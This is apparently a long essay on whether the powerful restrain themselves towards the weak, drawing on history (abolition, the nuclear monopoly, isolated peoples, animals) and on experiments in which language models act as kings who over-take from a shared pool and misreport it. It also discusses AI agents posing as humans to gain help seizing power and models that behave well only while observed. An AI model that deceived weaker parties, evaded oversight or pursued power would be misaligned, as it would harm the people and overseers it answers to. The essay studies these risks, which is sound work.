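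Self-interest may have mattered in other ways. Robin Blackburn's *Gunboat Abolitionism* points out that victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had removed the threat of invasion, and that Parliament knew the United States was about to end slave imports and didn't want it to get the moral credit. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, an unfinished draft by Leon-Ablan (2024), credits the slaves themselves. It argues that revolts lowered the price of slaves in Jamaica, which would have made compensation more attractive to their owners. It also finds that members of Parliament whose constituents owned slaves in rebellious colonies were more likely to vote for abolition, and estimates that this explains 37 to 43 votes. If Leon-Ablan is right, the slaves weren't powerless, and emancipation in 1833 was partly a bargain. That wouldn't explain the ban of 1807, or why the navy kept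 patrolling off Africa for another thirty years.

Economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied the parliamentary votes on ending Britain's anti-slavery patrols. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they found that ideology was the main reason members voted to continue the patrols, which then took up over 14 per cent of the fleet.

Britain's opposition to slavery still had limits. In 1846 Parliament stopped protecting sugar from the British colonies, where labour was now free, a policy that had cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. Brazil and Cuba grew more sugar for the British market and bought more slaves to grow it. By the late 1840s slave traders were shipping over 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak of the trade in the 1780s. The navy also reduced its anti-slavery squadron when it needed ships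 for the Opium War and the Crimean War.

Britain was also much rougher with weak countries than with strong ones. It searched Portuguese ships without permission from 1839 and Brazilian ones from 1845, and in 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours to burn slave ships. When the United States objected to British searches in 1841 and 1858, Britain backed down. Even the people Britain rescued had little say in what happened to them, since an 1807 law let officials enlist them in the armed forces or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years.

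### Four years with the only bomb

From 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. According to CrimeReads, President Harry Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing the day after the attack on Nagasaki. A cabinet member wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. Japan offered to surrender that day, though, so Truman gave up little by stopping. Four days later, when Japan had still not given a final answer, he reportedly told a British diplomat that he might have to order another atomic attack.

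The Soviet Union was the harder case, because the United States could expect to lose its nuclear monopoly if it waited. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of striking first became widespread among American planners, but that its advocates were often cryptic about it because it offended a strong national belief in never striking first. Their felt need to be cryptic suggests that the belief had some influence on them.

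But the nuclear monopoly gave the United States much less power than it might seem. In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, when the country had enough material for one or two, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes a plan made when the whole stockpile was nine bombs. The planners didn't know how few there were, and they expected to lose up to 35 per cent of their bombers. *The inception of the U.S.-led nuclear alliance system* describes a later plan to drop 133 bombs on about seventy Soviet cities in thirty days. In 1949 a committee of officers concluded that even an attack of this size would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union or stop its army from overrunning western Europe.

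The Soviet Union could have punished an American attack severely, even without a bomb of its own. The American monopoly was a large advantage in one weapon but not a full power asymmetry, so Truman's restraint in those years is weak evidence about how anyone behaves with one. Korea is a somewhat better test. Between 1950 and 1953 the United States lost more than 30,000 men there, and it didn't use any of its hundreds of bombs, even though North Korea and China had none. But the Soviet Union had a few by then, and the idea of using the bomb alarmed America's allies.

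### Peoples left alone

The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, and number perhaps 50 to 200. They shoot arrows at people who land. India, which has the world's largest population and a modern navy, stopped sending officials with gifts in the 1990s, and its policy since then has been to leave the islanders alone. In 2018 the islanders killed John Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally. Indian police arrested the fishermen who had taken him there but did not pursue the islanders, and gave up trying to recover his body.

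India's decision to leave the Sentinelese alone is about as clear an example of unenforced restraint as the record offers, since India needs nothing from them and hardly anyone could have punished it for doing otherwise. India also gives up little by staying away, because the island is small and has no harbour or known wealth. It has been less careful where it had more to gain. On Great Nicobar, farther south, the government has approved a port, an airport and a new town for roughly $9 billion, although the Shompen, a few hundred people who mostly avoid outsiders, live in the island's forests. In 2002 the Supreme Court ordered the closure of a road through the forest of another group, the Jarawa, but the local administration kept it open, and tourists went on driving through to look at them.

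Most isolated peoples live in the Amazon. Survival International, which campaigns for them, counts at least 196 groups in ten countries. Reports on its survey give different figures for Brazil, 115 in Agência Brasil (2025) and 124 in Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025).

Brazilian governments sent missions to force contact with isolated peoples well into the 1980s, according to Latin America Bureau's *Profit-seeking threatens to wipe out the world's last uncontacted tribes*. In 1987 they adopted a rule against forced contact. Some of the officials who pressed for the change had led such missions and had watched the people they contacted die of influenza and measles. The policy has lasted nearly forty years, and The Week's *The world's uncontacted peoples under threat* notes that it has allowed many of these populations to grow.

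The 1987 rule was never repealed, but it has held unevenly because these peoples live on land that loggers, miners and ranchers want. Successive governments left the responsible agency short of money and staff. Critics quoted by The Week say this is because isolated peoples don't vote. The agency also has to prove that a group exists before the state will protect its land. Agência Brasil reports a huge backlog of unconfirmed groups, who can do little to speed up the process because they hide from outsiders. Protection has also varied with who was in office. DT Next's *Silent genocides* reports that it weakened under President Jair Bolsonaro and that his successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has tried to rebuild it.

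Courts can help a little. In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Ecuador had failed to protect two isolated groups in Yasuní National Park. Survival International warns that half of all isolated groups could disappear within ten years. That forecast comes from a campaign group and may be too gloomy, but even peaceful contact can kill, because people without immunity can die of ordinary flu.

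### Dogs and chickens

People have dominated other animals for thousands of years, and no animal has ever organised a revolt or argued for better treatment. Farmers depend on their animals completely, but this gives the animals no leverage, because they can't withhold what they produce until conditions improve. In the grazing land example, being useful protected the weaker side only if it could refuse to work.

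Farmers and slaughterhouses now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Roughly nine in ten are chickens, most of which spend their lives in crowded sheds. Fishing fleets probably catch another one to two trillion wild fish, but nobody counts them, so researchers estimate the number from the weight of the catch.

Many countries have laws against cruelty to animals, although animals have no power to demand them. Britain passed one to protect cattle and horses in 1822. Two years later William Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign against slavery in Parliament, helped to found the first society to enforce it. But these laws tend not to cover practices that would be expensive to change. An American law of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to stun cattle and pigs before killing them, but the government doesn't apply it to poultry, which make up well over 95 per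 cent of the land animals slaughtered in the country. The European Union banned the barest cages for hens in 2012 but still allows larger ones. About 63 per cent of Californian voters approved minimum space for hens, pigs and calves in 2018, but about the same share of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming in 2022.

The same people can be very generous to animals they know. Americans spend around $150 billion a year on their pets, and some will pay thousands for an operation on an elderly cat. The law forbids them to torture the cat but doesn't make them pay for the surgery. They pay out of affection, which resembles the care that parents give to children. A pig is probably about as intelligent as a dog and no better able to defend itself, so neither power nor intelligence can explain why people keep dogs as pets and eat pigs. Owners name their dogs, live with them and get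 company in return for the money they spend, whereas treating pigs well would only raise the price of their food.

Most people who eat pork believe that cruelty to animals is wrong. They may think, perhaps rightly, that ordinary farming isn't cruel, or that a pig's interests count for much less than a person's. But the people who benefit have also decided how far the rule applies, and the pigs have no way to challenge the decision. Affection doesn't correct this, because people feel it for particular animals and the rest are no better off.

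### Has conquest gone out of use?

Writers on AI often compare a powerful AI that doesn't share human aims to the Spaniards in the Americas. But in 2025 a writer on an online forum observed that most civilised peoples have stopped taking land from weaker ones and now condemn colonialism, and asked whether an AI with the same ethics would therefore be unlikely to disempower humanity. The writer also asked whether such an ethic is stable.

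Before 1945, strong states often annexed weaker ones entirely. Since then they have seldom succeeded, though they still try, as Iraq did in Kuwait in 1990 and Russia did in Ukraine in 2022. Whether this change has any implications for AI depends on what caused it.

One cause was that conquest stopped being profitable. A modern economy is harder to loot than a gold mine, and colonised peoples had acquired rifles, political parties and foreign support. France left Algeria in 1962 after nearly eight years of war and hundreds of thousands of deaths. The French army was still stronger, but Algerians had become strong enough to enforce some restraint by making French rule too hard to sustain.

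Third parties also constrained strong states. Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956 and withdrew within weeks, largely because the United States refused to support the pound while they stayed. Iraq held Kuwait for seven months before an American-led coalition drove it out.

Conscience is harder to detect, but there are signs of it. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared, by 89 votes to none, that colonialism should end. Britain, France and Portugal, which all still had colonies, abstained along with six other countries. Their governments may only have been embarrassed, but governments feel embarrassed only when they think their audience, including their own voters, believes that colonialism should end. Portugal was a dictatorship with a censored press, and it kept its African colonies until 1974, when officers tired of fighting there overthrew the government. This suggests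 that public opinion at home led Britain and France to give up their colonies sooner, though voters may have objected to the casualties and taxes as well as to the injustice.

All three causes grew stronger in the same few decades, so we can't separate their effects by looking at the dates. The isolated peoples of the Amazon are a better test, because they still can't fight back, their land is still valuable and outsiders seldom look. Their governments condemn colonialism and have passed laws to protect them, but miners and loggers take the land whenever enforcement slackens. Conscience helped to produce the laws, but it hasn't been enough to make people obey them.

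The forum argument has another difficulty. The societies that gave up colonies also kill 80 billion land animals a year, and an AI that shared their ethics would share both attitudes. It might see humans as a people with rights, or as creatures that deserve kindness when it is convenient. An AI that learned its ethics from human writing would have some reason to choose the former, because nearly all of that writing puts humans first. But the forum argument depends on the unproven assumption that it would, and the human record contains no case of a far stronger species deciding how to treat people.

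### When restraint is likely

| Case | What restraint cost | Who could punish its absence | Did the strong need the weak? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the slave trade | Up to 1.8% of national income a year | British voters | For labour, which they could force | About 60 years |
| United States, 1945–49 | A chance to keep its monopoly | The Soviet army in Europe | No | Four years |
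| India and the Sentinelese | Almost nothing | Hardly anyone | No | About 30 years so far |
| Brazil and isolated peoples | Timber, gold and farmland | Courts, weakly | No | Since 1987, with lapses |
| Farm animals | Dearer food | Only other people | Yes, but not their goodwill | Since 1822, on a few points |
| Pets | Often thousands of dollars | Courts, for cruelty only | For company | Usually the pet's lifetime |

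The strong sometimes restrain themselves even when nobody forces them to. Fear of punishment doesn't explain why India leaves the Sentinelese alone, why people pay for a cat's operation or why the Sheffield cutlers signed their petition. Such restraint seems most likely when it requires very little sacrifice or when the strong have grown fond of particular weak individuals. But people don't always make even small sacrifices. Better conditions for chickens would add only modestly to most families' food bills in rich countries, and most chickens still don't have them. This should worry anyone who expects the very powerful to be generous because they would give up so little.

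Costly restraint towards strangers is much rarer. Kaufmann and Pape found only one clear large-scale case between states, Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. The campaign depended on a minority who cared intensely, but also on that minority's power to bring down a government in Parliament and on two parties competing for its votes. The slaves benefited from this division among the strong. Leopold faced a similar division in Belgium but, for most of his rule, not in the Congo.

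## Tests of AI systems placed over weaker parties

Researchers can test how power affects language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can give a model power over others in a game, replay the game without that power, and read the reasoning that the model writes out before each move. Historians can't rerun Leopold's reign in the same way to see how he would have ruled the Congo if it had had a parliament.

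### Kings ruling over copies

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts the human bosses-and-kings experiment for language models. Four agents, all copies of one model, share a pool of $120. Each earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of whatever the group leaves, the same payoffs the students had. The students played only once, but the agents play up to twelve rounds, and the remainder doubles after each round, up to the original $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses.

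In the basic version, all four agents are equals and choose at the same time. A boss moves last but has the same $30 limit as everyone else, while a king moves last and has no limit.

If the three ordinary players, called peasants in the king's version, each take $12 in the first round, $84 is left for the king to choose from.

| King takes | King earns this round | Each peasant earns | Left in the pool | Pool next round |
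|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $21 | $25 | $84 | $120 |
| $24 | $23 | $19 | $60 | $120 |
| $60 | $26 | $10 | $24 | $48 |
| $84 | $28 | $4 | $0 | $0 |

A king who takes everything earns $5 more in this round than one who takes $24, but earns nothing in later rounds. If the peasants kept taking $12, a king who took $24 in each of the first eleven rounds and emptied the pool in the twelfth would earn $281.

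Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. The next table gives the number of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds. It also gives the average share of the remaining money that the king took, in the version where the king can't misreport the pool.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may misreport | King's share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 30% |
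| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 26% |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Grok-4.1 (fast version) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The pool lasted in 52 of 55 runs among equals, 36 under a boss, 15 under a king and 7 under a king who could misreport it. Compared with play among equals, the pool's survival rate fell, on average across models, by 34.5 per cent under a boss, 72.7 per cent under a king and 87.3 per cent under a king who could misreport.

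The pool can survive even when the powerful agent takes more than an equal share. In nearly every round, the boss running on GPT-5 took about $30 while its three workers took about $9 each. The pool survived because the workers' restraint kept the total to about $57, just under the $60 that the group can take without shrinking the pool. Bosses running on the DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini models also took more than an equal share in at least 85 per cent of rounds.

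The king's average share can also make it look more moderate than it was. Llama's king averaged 40 per cent because it took $60 of the $75 available in the first round and nothing in the second, when the peasants took all that remained.

Borah also compares the models' first round with the human experiment, but uses a human average of $18.16 that leaves out the first $30. By that measure, GPT-4o's kings were the most like people, taking $17.40, and the two greediest models took three to four times as much as people did. Four of the six models compared took less than the students' full average of about $48, and only Llama and GPT-4o-mini took more. The models had a reason for restraint that the students lacked, because they had eleven more rounds to play.

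### Lost restraint or a different best move?

Greed can't fully explain why so many pools died early, because a greedy king who looks ahead keeps the pool alive. GPT-4o-mini's king didn't look ahead. In one run the peasants left $78, and the king worked out its payoff for that round at several amounts, took $72 and left $6. The same model could do the sums when Borah tested it separately. It answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly, and all six models that took the tests scored at least 92 per cent on questions that compared grabbing now with earning more over several rounds. (The prompts that Borah prints never mention that the pool dies below $12, so the king may have expected its $6 to double. It would still have been a terrible plan.)

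GPT-4o-mini's choices did change with its position, though. As an equal, it took $18 in one run when it could have taken $30, and as a boss it took the full $30. One possible reason is that the last player knows exactly how much remains and can calculate its payoff, while the others have to guess what everyone else will do and tend to take a fair share.

The king did change the peasants' best move. A peasant who expects the king to take everything will earn only a third of what it grabs first, so it should grab the full $30. In one run all three of o3's peasants reasoned this way, and GPT-5's peasants often did too. Borah mainly blames this reasoning for GPT-5's failures under a king, so those pools collapsed largely because the peasants feared the king. By contrast, Gemini's peasants took more than an equal share in every round, but its king hardly ever did, and the pool lasted.

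The last round is the best test of restraint, since the king then has no future income to protect and the peasants can't respond. GPT-4o's king was one of the two most successful at sustaining the pool, and it took around $15 a round through the eleventh round. In the twelfth it took about $75, and it wrote in its reasoning that "there is no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". The extra $60 earned the king $5 and cost the three peasants $45 between them.

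Equals did the same thing. Four copies of Llama earned a total of $920 in every run, the amount they would earn by taking $15 each for eleven rounds and $30 each in the last. Grok and Gemini had the same total. (Borah reports elsewhere that no equal ever took too much, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.) So for these models at least, restraint among equals was much like Ruth's towards her neighbour's tools, in that it ended when they had nothing more to lose.

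The fall in survival is therefore little evidence about whether power destroys moral restraint, because there isn't much sign of moral restraint in the game to begin with. Most of the fall seems to come from short-sighted kings and frightened peasants. It may also be wrong to expect scruples here. The prompts give each agent a formula for its payoff without telling it to maximise that payoff, but many of the models wrote that this was their goal. People also play board games to win, and bankrupting a friend at Monopoly isn't generally considered wrong.

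### A king who may lie

In the last version, the king sees the true size of the pool and announces a figure for it to the peasants before they choose. Across the six models that Borah analysed, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the pool, which would encourage the peasants to leave more. GPT-4o-mini's king overstated it, and in one run announced $150, more than the pool can ever hold.

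This isn't quite lying in the ordinary sense, because the king was told in the prompt that its figure didn't need to be true, and the peasants were told that it might not be. It still mattered who had the information. When the king could misreport, its average share of the remaining money rose from about 56 to 65 per cent, although the pool didn't collapse detectably sooner.

Deceit and greed didn't always go together. o3's king misreported the pool in 39 of 43 rounds but took only about a fifth of the remaining money on average, half of what it took as an ordinary king. In one run it announced $80 when the pool held $120, then took nothing. Someone judging that king by its honesty would have expected it to treat the peasants far worse than it did.

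The models' written reasoning is not a reliable guide to their behaviour either. Two people read 360 samples of it and labelled each as concerned with the group or with the agent's own payoff. They labelled 80 per cent of GPT-5's samples as boss as concerned with the group, but in that role it took more than an equal share in every round. Only a quarter of its samples as king got that label, and none of its samples as misreporting king did. Each role had only ten samples, so the exact percentages mean little.

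Each version was also run only five times. Borah used a setting that makes a model's answers almost the same each time, so in several cases the five runs were practically one game repeated. Every king ruled over copies of itself, so it was no cleverer than its peasants. The peasants couldn't talk, punish the king or act together, which are the ways Boehm's foragers kept bullies down. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3, date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

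The word "king" doesn't seem to explain the results. Borah reran that version with two models, calling the king Agent D and the peasants Agent A, and got nearly the same outcomes.

### Rank and obedience

A king in Borah's game has power because the rules give it more of the money, but power can also come from other people's deference. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave six models high- or low-status roles from 14 pairs, such as school principal and teacher or head chef and sous-chef, and had them talk to each other.

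In one test, an agent tried to change the mind of another agent that was either senior or junior to it. Every model was more persuasive in the senior role. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, the senior agent succeeded in 30.9 per cent of conversations and the junior agent in 25 per cent. With GPT-5, the figures were 18.2 and 15.7 per cent.

In another test, one agent asked the other for something that a model should refuse. GPT-5 complied with 7.4 per cent of these requests when a senior agent made them and 5.2 per cent when a junior one did, and the other models showed gaps of a similar size. The requests came from a standard list that includes asking for a dirty joke, and many were nothing like the orders that Trapp's policemen received. Another copy of GPT-5 judged the results and agreed with human judges on about 80 per cent of a sample.

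Larger models generally showed smaller gaps. A written instruction to ignore rank made little difference to the small open models. Given the same instruction, GPT-5 almost stopped complying with anyone or being persuaded by anyone, which is a drawback when its own answer might be wrong.

These results are about how the weaker party behaves. The researchers supplied the improper requests, so we can't tell whether seniority would have led an agent to make them. Deference still matters, because subordinates who refuse a powerful agent's orders can stop some of the harm. In the Congo and at Józefów, the people at the top needed others to carry out their orders. If an AI system commands other AI systems, their readiness to refuse could protect people in the same way. The gaps here are only a few percentage points, but a senior agent refused by one subordinate can ask another.

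*I Want to Break Free!* (2024) imitated Zimbardo's prison experiment, the best-known human experiment on rank, by putting language models into the roles of a guard and a prisoner in 200 scenarios and 2,000 conversations. Some of the conversations turned hostile even when the instructions didn't give the guard a nasty personality. The models' training data almost certainly included accounts of Zimbardo's experiment, so a model that plays a brutal guard may be acting out a famous story, much as Zimbardo's own guards tried to give the experimenters what they wanted.

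### Helping someone else take power

People also ask AI systems to help them gain power over others. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested how 12 American and 12 Chinese models respond. In each of its 576 requests, the user wants to gain power, wants someone else to lose it, or wants to take it from someone else. None of the requests specified a method, so a model couldn't refuse because the method was illegal or cruel.

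On average the models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else. All 24 models refused the first kind least often and the third kind most often. Each model's average refusal rate, which also counts a set of comparison requests that shifted no power, ranged from 1.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 35.2 per cent for Grok 4.3.

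Models refused 13.8 per cent of the time when the user wanted to take power from an individual, and 41.3 per cent of the time when the user wanted to take it from a whole society. Refusals of the comparison requests showed no such rise, so the mention of a society doesn't by itself explain the difference. Models therefore gave less protection to individuals, who are usually less able to resist than a society is. That may be reasonable, since taking power from one person can be as harmless as winning a promotion that a colleague wanted, while taking it from a society affects millions.

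Martorell and colleagues also varied how powerful the user already was, from newcomer to dominant. This bears more directly on the question of unequal power, but it made less difference. They detected no effect within any one of the three kinds of request, and only a modest rise in refusals when they combined them. If a model were protecting the weak from the strong, its refusals should depend heavily on the user's power.

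Whether the user was human had a larger effect on refusals. When the user said it was an AI agent, meaning a system that acts on its own towards a goal, the models refused 29.7 per cent of requests to take power from others, compared with 21.8 per cent for human users. (The human figure is slightly lower than before because this comparison leaves out requests about health.) Refusals of the comparison requests rose less, from 20.3 to 23.3 per cent, so saying it was an AI agent raised refusals more when the request was for power. This extra increase was largest when an individual would lose power.

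That is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about AI systems helping one another to take control. But the agents got at least some help with about 70 per cent of their requests to take power. A model also has no good way to check who is writing to it, so, as Martorell and colleagues point out, an AI agent could get more help by posing as a human.

The test covers only the model's first answer, and a user who keeps asking might do better. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. When they turned it on for eight models in a preliminary check, refusals fell on average. One automated judge marked all the answers, and it agreed with the human majority on 88 per cent of a sample of 60.

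More importantly, a model sacrifices nothing by refusing to help someone else take power. Many people who owned no slaves would have refused to help a neighbour buy one, but we can't infer from that how they would have acted if they had owned a plantation.

### Bargaining with a weaker side

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested models in price negotiations, where they had something to gain. Some models had a strong outside option and plenty of time, while others had a weak option and a deadline. On the bargaining account, the stronger side should demand more and concede less. Most models did not follow this pattern. Sellers in weak positions still opened with very high prices, and models tended to concede more from strong positions than from weak ones.

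*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes negotiating agents that knew what the other side wanted but got no better deals as a result. They moved their offers towards what the other side preferred without getting anything they wanted in exchange, probably because they were bad at using an advantage rather than because they were generous.

More capable models may already be better at getting favorable deals from weaker ones. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini over supply contracts. They reached a deal every time, and GPT-5.2 got more of the profit both as buyer and as seller, mainly by holding out longer. The more capable model didn't reliably do better when the two came from different developers.

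The three experiments used different games, so they can't establish a trend, and there is nothing wrong with getting a good price. But the results suggest that a model that treats a weaker party gently may stop doing so once it learns to notice its advantage. Similarly, the king played by GPT-4o-mini might stop being ruthless if the model learned to plan ahead. To tell whether a model has scruples, researchers need cases in which it clearly understands that it could gain by harming someone and would face no consequences.

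### Power that nobody can take back

Some of those cases would be easy to set up. Researchers could make a strong model king over much weaker ones and let it play a single round, as the students did. They could first ask it what a king may fairly take, as Bendahan and colleagues asked their leaders, and then see whether it keeps to its answer. They could also vary whether the peasants can retaliate while keeping the money the same.

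Even then, the king would have power only inside the game. No current AI system holds secure power over the people it deals with, because its developer can retrain it or switch it off and its users can go elsewhere. A model that behaves well today does so under those conditions, and we can't remove them to see how it would behave otherwise.

A related problem is that a model may behave better when it is observed. Players in the dictator game gave less when even the experimenters couldn't see their choices. Researchers can't offer a model the same privacy, because they need to record what it does, and a capable model may recognise an artificial game about kings and peasants as a test. They can disguise the test, but more capable models need a more convincing disguise.

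The tests are also too short to show the slow change that Douglass saw in Sophia Auld. In an ordinary test, a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout. The model can respond to earlier events in the game, but having power doesn't alter it as months of ownership altered her. If developers kept training a system on the results of its own decisions while it held power over people, it might change in a similar way. Nobody could safely run that experiment with real power, and in a simulation the researchers would still be in charge.

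## What the human record implies for a far more capable AI

Nobody can safely give an AI system permanent power over people to see what it does, so forecasts have to rely on creatures that have already held power, and people are the obvious choice. The hopeful version of this reasoning starts from scruples like Thorstad's about robbing a bank. The evidence about power weakens that version, but whether it also gives us a reason for fear is a separate question.

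### The argument in steps

1. People keep moral rules more often than self-interest would predict, although evolution and learning both reward results. This suggests that training an AI system on results could give it moral constraints.
2. Researchers and historians have mostly seen this rule-keeping among rough equals, or among people who had to answer to somebody.
3. When one side became far stronger and nobody could hold it to account, its rule-keeping often weakened.
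4. An AI far more capable than people, which didn't need them and which they couldn't switch off, would have a greater advantage over them than any adult has had over another.

The modest conclusion is that good conduct among equals is little evidence of how a far more capable AI would treat people. The strong conclusion is that the AI would probably harm them. Someone who accepts only the modest conclusion has lost a reason for confidence but may still not know what to expect.

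The first premise shows that a process that rewards results can produce restraint that lasts without enforcement. Norwegian diplomats, for example, could have parked illegally in New York without penalty but didn't, and a minority of the policemen at Józefów refused to kill. But a developer can't tell from this how often such a process would produce restraint. Evolution has rewarded results in millions of species and, as far as anyone knows, has produced moral rules in only one.

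The next two premises have exceptions. Parents and pet owners restrain themselves towards the helpless, and the cruelties people remember are a skewed sample, which is why the third premise says "often". The fourth premise is conditional, because greater intelligence wouldn't give an AI this advantage while it still needed people to run the power stations, or while they could turn it off. That premise also compares the AI's power only with the power adults have over one another, since a farmer's power over a chicken is already about as large as power can be. Anyone who thinks that people's treatment of other species is the nearest precedent can make a much shorter argument for the strong conclusion.

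### What good conduct among equals can prove

Bayes' rule shows why the modest conclusion holds. To update the odds between two explanations in light of some evidence, we multiply the old odds by the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to follow a moral rule because it has internalised the rule or because it fears the consequences of breaking it. Among equals, she expects a 90% chance of good conduct in either case. Once the agent has great power, she expects an 80% chance if it has internalised the rule and a 20% chance if it followed the rule out of fear.

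| What she sees | Probability if internalised | Probability if enforced | Chance of internalised restraint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct among equals | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Good conduct with great power | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A lapse with great power | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the restraint is internalised. Good conduct among equals has a probability of 0.9 whether or not it is, so seeing such conduct leaves the odds unchanged. A lapse under great power has a probability of 0.2 if the restraint is internalised and 0.8 if it is not. A single lapse therefore changes the odds to 1 to 4, and the chance that the restraint is internalised falls from 50 to 20 per cent.

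A long clean record is stronger evidence of internalised restraint than a short one, provided that each good deed is a fresh test with some chance of exposing someone who behaves well only for fear of being caught. Perhaps people like Ruth, who leaves her neighbour's tools alone because he would tell the street, occasionally help themselves when they are sure nobody will find out. Suppose internalised restraint led to good conduct among equals 95 times in 100 and enforced restraint 90 times. Ten good deeds would then raise the chance that a person's restraint is internalised from 50 to 63 per cent, and a hundred would raise it above 99. But if somebody was watching each time, Ruth would have behaved well on all hundred occasions, and the observer's estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

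The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are only illustrations, and the closer together they are, the weaker the evidence from a lapse. A bigger limit is that the recorded lapses were all human. Suppose someone puts the chance that a vastly powerful AI would treat people well at 50 per cent on other grounds. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the AI would react to power as people do, and in that case she would lower her estimate to 30 per cent. Her overall estimate is then 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50, or 42 per cent, which is only slightly below where she started. To reach the strong conclusion from history, she would need a fifth premise, that an AI would respond to power much as people have.

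### Would an AI share the human weakness?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about the dangers of AI, doubted that power would corrupt an AI. He thought men evolved to exploit power because those who used it to take more wives and feed their own children better left more descendants. A man who announced this plan would never have become chief. So evolution favoured men who sincerely believed that the old chief was corrupt and that they would do better, but who then enjoyed the privileges of power and thought they deserved them.

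Yudkowsky once felt the temptation to abuse power himself. After a reporter wrote a hostile article about him, he was drafting his own account when he realised that he could make the reporter look bad and nobody would contradict him. The thought alone gave him a rush of pleasure that took a few minutes to fade.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, called the tendency to be corrupted by power "a specific biological adaptation" and wrote that it would not appear by itself in a Friendly AI, meaning one whose builders had already succeeded in giving it good aims. But he has spent much of his career arguing that AI systems in general would not be safe with power.

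His evolutionary story also has a gap, which he acknowledged. If Boehm is right, foraging bands rarely let anyone become a chief who could take many wives, so natural selection had little opportunity to favor men who abused that position. The despots with hundreds of women came later, with farming.

One of Yudkowsky's readers offered a simpler explanation. A builder who does favours for his friends is a good friend, but if he becomes a politician and keeps doing them, he is corrupt. His character hasn't changed, but his habits now harm other people. An AI could also become more harmful as it gained power, even if it had no desire for power. A slight bias in how a system ranks job applicants does limited harm when one firm uses it, but would ruin many lives if the system filled every job in a country.

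So whether an AI would share the human weakness depends on why people have it.

| Why people behave worse with power | What would have to be true of an AI |
|---|---|
| They discover that they enjoy dominating others | It has picked up a similar taste, perhaps from human writing |
| They were always willing but lacked the opportunity | It has aims that people stand in the way of |
| Ruthless people are more likely to win power | Developers, customers or competition favour ruthless systems |
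| Nobody can punish them any more | Its good conduct depended on oversight |

Yudkowsky's argument deals only with the taste for domination. An agent that behaved well because of oversight has a reason to stop when the oversight ends, whether or not it evolved that taste.

The same argument removes some grounds for hope. Evolution gave humans sympathy and a sense of fairness as well as a taste for domination, so if an AI needn't inherit the last, it needn't inherit the first two either. An AI without sympathy or a sense of fairness would treat people well or badly depending on whether they were useful or in the way. That isn't very reassuring, because much of the worst treatment in the historical record came from greed and indifference. Casement found chiefs and soldiers along the Congo who were trying to fill a quota, and few of them seem to have enjoyed it.

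Developers train language models on human writing, which contains both cruelty and conscience. That writing probably makes people seem more moral than they are, since people like Jefferson wrote against slavery and went on owning slaves. A system that learned its morals from what people write might therefore learn better ones than people practise. But it could also learn what people approve of without being motivated by it. One model correctly answered every question about how much could be taken sustainably from a shared pool, yet emptied the pool when given the role of king. Developers also train models to complete tasks, and nobody knows how much of what the models learned from writing would survive much more of that training.

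### Rules learned from someone stronger

An AI learns its constraints while its developers can still watch, correct and retrain it. Good conduct among equals is weak evidence of how a party would behave with far more power, and an AI's good conduct at this stage is even weaker evidence, because the less powerful party has more reason to behave. A system that had only learned to avoid correction would pass almost every test its developers knew how to set.

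But children learn rules this way too. Their parents are bigger than they are, control the food and see most of what they do, and many children still keep the rules when they grow up. Decades later, some of them gain power over their parents, who may be frail or confused by then. This may be the closest human parallel to an AI that outgrows its developers, and most adult children treat their parents decently. The World Health Organization estimates that about one in six people aged 60 or over living in the community suffers some form of abuse each year from relatives, carers or others they trust. The parallel is still too comforting, because an adult child usually loves the parent and has to consider how the police and the rest of the family would react to mistreatment.

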